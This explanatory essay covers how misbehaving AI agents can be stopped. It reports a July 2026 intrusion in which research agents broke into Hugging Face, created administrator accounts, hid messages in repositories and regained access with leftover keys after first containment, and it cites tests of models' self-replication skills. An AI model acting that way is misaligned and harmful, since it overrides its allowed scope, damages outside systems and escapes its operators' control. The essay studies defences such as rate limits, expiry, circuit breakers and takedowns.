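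METR does this kind of work itself, so it is not a neutral judge of whether the work is needed. Its review of the Hugging Face intrusion still supports the proposal, because it explained the agents' motive better than either company did. The review also shows the limits of voluntary access, since OpenAI could remove non-public information from it.

Companies may reasonably object that transcripts of an attack contain working methods for breaking into systems, along with other people's credentials and data. Investigators could study the transcripts under confidentiality and publish only their conclusions, but readers would then have to take those conclusions on trust. Without a law or contract to enforce it, METR's proposal also cannot stop a developer from choosing a friendly investigator or refusing an investigation altogether.

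The access METR asks for is also limited to the developer's side. Its review could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but noze notes that no outside party has confirmed the forensic evidence. An investigator with both companies' logs could determine when the agents first ran commands on the outside application and whether they altered Hugging Face's code.

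## How can a misbehaving bot be stopped when nobody controls the whole system?

An investigation can take months, but someone has to stop the bot before most of the facts are known. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight of an AI agent requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. When an agent acts on another organisation's systems, each organisation may have only some of these. When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in July 2026, it had evidence of the attack and full authority over its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

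### What each party can stop

Suppose the company's purchasing agent malfunctions and keeps ordering servers from every supplier it can find. Several parties can intervene, but no single intervention stops everything.

| Party | What it can do | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Stop the program, revoke its credentials, cut its outbound network access | Orders already placed, and programs the agent started elsewhere |
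| An affected owner, such as a supplier | Block or slow the agent's requests, replace stolen credentials, rebuild damaged systems | The agent itself, which can move on to other suppliers |
| A marketplace or payment service | Suspend the agent's identity, delay settlement, pause all trading | The agent's dealings outside that service |
| The maintainer of a tool directory | Withdraw a harmful tool | Copies already installed, and instructions that agents have saved |
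| The firm that hosts the agent or its model | Close the account or shut down the machine | Copies at other hosts |

The operator can usually do the most, because it can end the agent's dealings with everyone at once. It still has to deal with what the agent leaves behind. If the agent has copied a credential into a shared file, anyone who finds the file can use the credential until someone revokes it. Revoking a credential is much easier if each agent has its own. OpenAI explains in its technical report that many of its research programs shared one credential for the internal software package service. Revoking that credential would have cut off all of them.

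A credential that expires quickly limits the damage even if nobody revokes it, but the access tokens that agents in OpenAI's tests obtained on 9 July were valid for a year. Expiry does not help once an agent has the key that a service uses to sign credentials, because the agent can make new ones until the owner replaces the key. OpenAI's agents had such a key on 13 July.

A supplier can block the runaway purchasing agent, or limit it to a few orders an hour, without anyone's permission. The limit lets a genuine order through while the supplier checks with the company. A shared service can protect many suppliers at once. A payment service may be the outsider best placed to intervene, because it can hold the money for orders on several marketplaces.

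### Why limits should come first

All of these parties have to notice the problem before they can react, and the bot keeps acting in the meantime. At 60 actions a minute, a bot takes 600 actions if someone stops it after ten minutes and 14,400 if someone stops it after four hours. A cap of 100 actions an hour, set beforehand, limits the four-hour total to 400 even if nobody is watching.

If 1,200 agents may each take 100 actions an hour, together they can take 120,000, so the operator needs a cap on the total as well as on each agent. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, because a single action can spend $15,000 or disclose a confidential file. So the operator might allow an agent 100 price enquiries an hour but only one payment a day. It should also ask the payment service to enforce the payment limit, in case the agent gains control of the system it runs on.

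A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a measurement passes a set limit. For example, a bookshop could reject any price change that would more than triple a book's price within a week. If a $100 book's price rose 27% a day, as the $23 million book's did, this rule would reject the fifth increase and leave the price at about $260. It would not catch a price that rose 1% a day, which would take 111 days to triple, so the shop would also need a second rule, such as a fixed maximum price.

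A clearance period helps only if someone reviews the deal before the period ends. Suppose a marketplace holds the $15,000 server order for 24 hours. If the company's staff review new orders every morning, they can see that the price is above the lowered $10,000 limit and cancel before the supplier ships anything. A four-hour hold would often end before the review. With 50 such orders a day, a 24-hour hold would keep $750,000 worth of stock waiting. Holding an order also cannot reverse a disclosure. To prevent one, the marketplace would have to hold the message before delivering it.

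### How email stops endless replies

Email systems had to stop bots from answering each other long before AI agents existed. Suppose two employees have switched on automatic holiday replies and one writes to the other. Without a safeguard, each automatic reply could trigger another. Under internet standards, programs should therefore mark automatic replies in the message's header and not answer messages with this mark. Many holiday-reply programs also answer each sender only once every few days.

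A hop limit works even if one program ignores these rules. Each mail server that forwards a message adds a line to its header, and a server rejects a message with too many of these lines, often around 100, so any correctly configured server on the route can end the loop.

A limit of 100 steps suits email because a looping message usually remains a single message. If each message triggers 3 more, a limit of five steps allows 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 messages, and a limit of ten allows 88,572. If each message triggers *k* more and the limit is *h* steps, the total is (*k*ʰ⁺¹ − *k*)/(*k* − 1), so the limit has to be low wherever messages multiply.

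Hop limits are harder to apply to AI agents, because agents often write a new message instead of forwarding the old one. In the Microsoft experiment where an agent turned a researcher's request into its own questionnaire, an ordinary hop count would have restarted at zero. To prevent this, the agent's harness would have to copy the count from each message the agent reads to every message that results from it, but it may be unclear which message led to which. A cap on total activity is a useful backstop. In Microsoft's relay test, the message stopped circulating when the agents reached their action limits.

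### Agents that carry labels and expire

*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, a podcast interview (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), discusses a proposal by Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, to give agents a limit similar to the one on data packets, the small units in which the Internet carries data. Each packet has a hop limit called time to live, which is a number no higher than 255. Each router reduces this number by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero.

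Zittrain is concerned about agents that keep running after the person who started them has lost interest. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or give an agent $500 to harass a person online, and then forget about it. He proposes that an agent stop after a set number of steps and not resume until a person restarts it. The limit could vary by type of agent.

Agents would also carry labels that identify them as agents and provide a way to reach whoever is responsible for them. Like a car's licence plate, a label would let the authorities trace the responsible party without showing their name to everyone. A pizza shop could then be suspicious of an unlabelled agent that ordered a thousand pizzas. A label that allowed a million steps might also prompt questions.

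Packets expire reliably because the routers that count their hops belong to many different organisations. The main difficulty with counting an agent's steps is that most of them happen inside its operator's own software, where a hostile operator can switch the counter off. Outsiders can count only the requests they receive. The proposal is therefore more useful against forgetful operators than hostile ones. Forgetfulness is still a real problem, as the *Agents of Chaos* experiment showed when agents started background programs that had no stopping condition.

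An agent could also avoid the limit by starting new agents, each with a fresh allowance. To prevent this, new agents would have to share what remains of the original allowance. If an agent has used 400 of its 1,000 steps and starts ten others, it could split the remaining 600 equally among them, giving each at most 60.

Someone with hundreds of halted agents may restart them all without checking them. Zittrain himself observes that people grant apps almost any permission to get past the prompt. The operator who left MJ Rathbun running after its attack on Scott Shambaugh would probably have restarted it too. A halt can also come at a bad moment, such as after the purchasing agent has paid but before it has arranged delivery. The agent should therefore stop accepting new work some steps before its limit and use the remaining steps to finish or cancel what it has started.

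Zittrain suggests encouraging operators to label their agents by capping the liability of those who do. If the cap were $100,000 and a labelled agent caused $1 million in damage, the victims would bear the other $900,000, and the operator would have less reason to be careful. But a victim may prefer a guaranteed $100,000 to an unlimited claim against someone nobody can find. Excluding reckless operators from the cap would restore some of the reason to be careful.

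These ideas are still far from a standard that every service applies. In March 2026, Zittrain co-organised a two-day workshop on infrastructure for agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), the Harvard research centre he directs, said the workshop produced "concrete, actionable ideas". A marketplace can make labels and expiry a condition of trading without waiting for a general standard.

### Containing the Hugging Face intrusion

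OpenAI first tried to contain the agents on 5 and 6 July, but it blocked only the routes it knew about, and agents soon got back onto the internet through a different weakness. The later response was much more extensive.

| Date in July 2026 | Step | Did it require the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hugging Face had cut the intruders' network access | No |
| By 16 | Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials | No |
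| 19 | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs | Yes |
| 20 | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages | Yes |
| 20 | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and initially denied all outbound network access to programs in the research environment | Yes |
| By 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and locked the weights | Yes |
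| 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it | Yes |
| 29 | OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because it was little used | Yes |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and nobody can run the model without a copy of them. OpenAI moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

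Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was attacking, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. This did not stop the tests at OpenAI, which continued for six more days. On 19 July, agents there broke into more of OpenAI's systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model and regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in storage. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also replaced the key and cleared the storage. OpenAI later rebuilt the compromised systems.

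Other organisations could have stopped parts of the attack. If they had known about the misuse, the firm where agents had stored stolen files could have suspended the account, and Modal or its customer could have shut down the application the agents had taken over. JFrog, which made the package software, could fix the flaws for all its users but could not stop OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a certain type at once, and to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alert. On the busiest day of the attack, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour against Hugging Face, so a stop within 30 minutes could still have allowed about 160 actions. Although OpenAI controlled its own machines, it took ten days after the 19 July alert to find the last version of the model.

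### When nobody can reach the operator

If the operator is unknown but the agent runs in one place, the firm hosting the agent can shut it down. Many agents also depend on a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can close the account. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had spread the agent's work over several model providers, so a single provider could have interrupted it but not stopped it for good. An agent that runs an open model on its operator's own computer does not depend on a model provider.

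A bot is harder to stop when copies of it run on many networks. Botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely, have posed this problem for decades. Most owners do not know their computers are infected. The usual remedy is to take over the servers that send commands to the infected computers.

In April 2011, with a court's permission, US authorities replaced the control servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details. The replacement server sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the malicious program. It had to repeat the command because the program started again whenever a computer restarted. Within about ten days, the number of requests that infected US computers sent for commands had fallen by roughly 90%. The program stayed on the computers until their owners, or the FBI with their consent, removed it.

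Police in several countries took over a larger botnet, Emotet, in January 2021. That April, they used its update system to make the program delete itself from infected computers. By November, criminals were rebuilding it. The takedown had disabled the network but left some of the people and skills needed to create another.

Taking over a control server works because infected computers wait for its commands. An agent that carries its own model can plan without such a server, so the same tactic might stop copies from coordinating but leave each one running. Investigators would then have to find every copy or persuade every host to remove its copy.

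A program released to repair other people's computers automatically can itself cause harm, as the Welchia worm did in August 2003. Another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and then looked for more computers. Its searches produced so much traffic that they disrupted whole networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004, but the disruption began within days of its release, so a limit on how fast it searched would have helped more. The author also had no way to know which computers could safely restart or accept the fix, since only their owners knew what they were running.

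### Can agents keep themselves running?

An agent without an operator would need computers to run on and money to pay for them. *On the Loose*, an essay written after the Hugging Face intrusion, calls an agent that can obtain both "self-sovereign". OpenAI's agents were not self-sovereign, because they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power. They ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models kept running on OpenAI's own machines, where staff could have cut the power as a last resort.

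Tests suggest models have been acquiring the necessary skills. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests covered separate skills, such as obtaining computing power or copying files, in simplified settings, and the institute thought models were then unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world. Newer models are more capable, so the 2025 results probably understate what agents can do now. But none of this evidence shows an agent supporting itself for long outside a test.

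Money may limit the spread of rogue agents more than skill does. Suppose a copy of an agent costs $10 an hour to run and earns $8. With $1,000 in savings, it can run for 500 hours, or about three weeks. If it earns $12 instead, it has another $1,000 after 500 hours and can start a second copy. The agents spread if each earns more than it costs, much as a harmful instruction spreads if each compromised agent compromises more than one other. *On the Loose* predicts that competition between agents will push pay for ordinary online work down to about the cost of running them, which could make crime more attractive. Payment services could slow the spread by freezing an agent's funds, and cloud companies could do so by refusing to rent it computers.

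The essay calls self-sovereign agents inevitable and reports that some well-resourced people have said they intend to release them. Its argument is plausible, since an agent with a long task has reason to preserve its access to computers and money. But this is a forecast, and the essay also says that nobody knows whether such agents would be profitable enough to become common.

### Global options against a rogue AI

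Local shutdowns might not be enough to stop a misbehaving bot that spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take quickly on its own. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better if the targets were known.

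Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States alone with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield many computers, perhaps including those running the AI. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, which people would need for their response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

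Shutting down the Internet could stop copies of a bot from spreading and coordinating, but nobody can switch off the whole network. More than 1,000 exchange points connect its parts, as do hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial systems, and a capable AI might find other routes.

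The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing resources. This is more targeted in principle, but Vermeer considers it speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. Welchia is a good reason to heed that warning.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is the priority. Used against any bot less dangerous than the one he imagines, those tools would do far more harm than the bot. Governments would also have to agree on who was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents, attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response.

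### The costs of stopping

Stopping the wrong activity can help an attacker. When Hugging Face began investigating the intrusion, it sent records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

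The evidence needed to stop a bot depends on the cost of stopping it by mistake. If a false stop costs *C* and stopping a harmful bot prevents damage *H*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose *H* is $100,000 and a short pause costs $500. The threshold is then about 0.5%, so an alert justifies a pause even if it comes from the detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were correct slightly less than 1% of the time. If a full shutdown costs $2,000, the threshold is about 2% and the same alert does not justify it. Staff can therefore act on weak evidence if they have a cheap, reversible measure, such as holding payments while the bot continues to read and compare offers.

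This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone who relies on the bot. If a marketplace suspends a software firm's signing key because of one bad purchasing agent, it also stops the agents of hundreds of other companies that use the same firm. During the Flash Crash, trading firms that withdrew to protect themselves left others without buyers. In 1988, many sites shut down their email to keep out the Morris worm, so they could not receive the message explaining how to stop it. Before a service cuts off a bot, it should know what depends on the bot and keep a separate channel open for instructions.

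Anyone who can stop a bot can also harm the person or company it works for. A marketplace that sells its own goods might suspend a rival's agent on a pretext, and a small supplier that depends on the marketplace could lose its business before anyone reviewed the decision. If several services shared a blacklist, one service's error would spread to all of them. *On the Loose* considers blacklisting every self-sovereign agent that runs on a model with a bad record. The essay expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and the threat of a blacklist would give those agents a reason to make future versions of themselves behave well. The blacklist would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong. The essay opposes a complete ban because agents with no access to lawful work might turn to crime.

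Jenkins and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to suspend or revoke an agent's approval. A reasonable rule would base that authority on how widely the stop applies and how long it lasts. Any owner could block an agent on its own systems, and a marketplace could suspend one for a day if it gave a reason. A longer suspension, or one that other services had to follow, would need a decision by someone who does not compete with the agent's principal. The Coreflood operation met a similar standard, because a court approved it before the authorities sent a command to anyone's computer.
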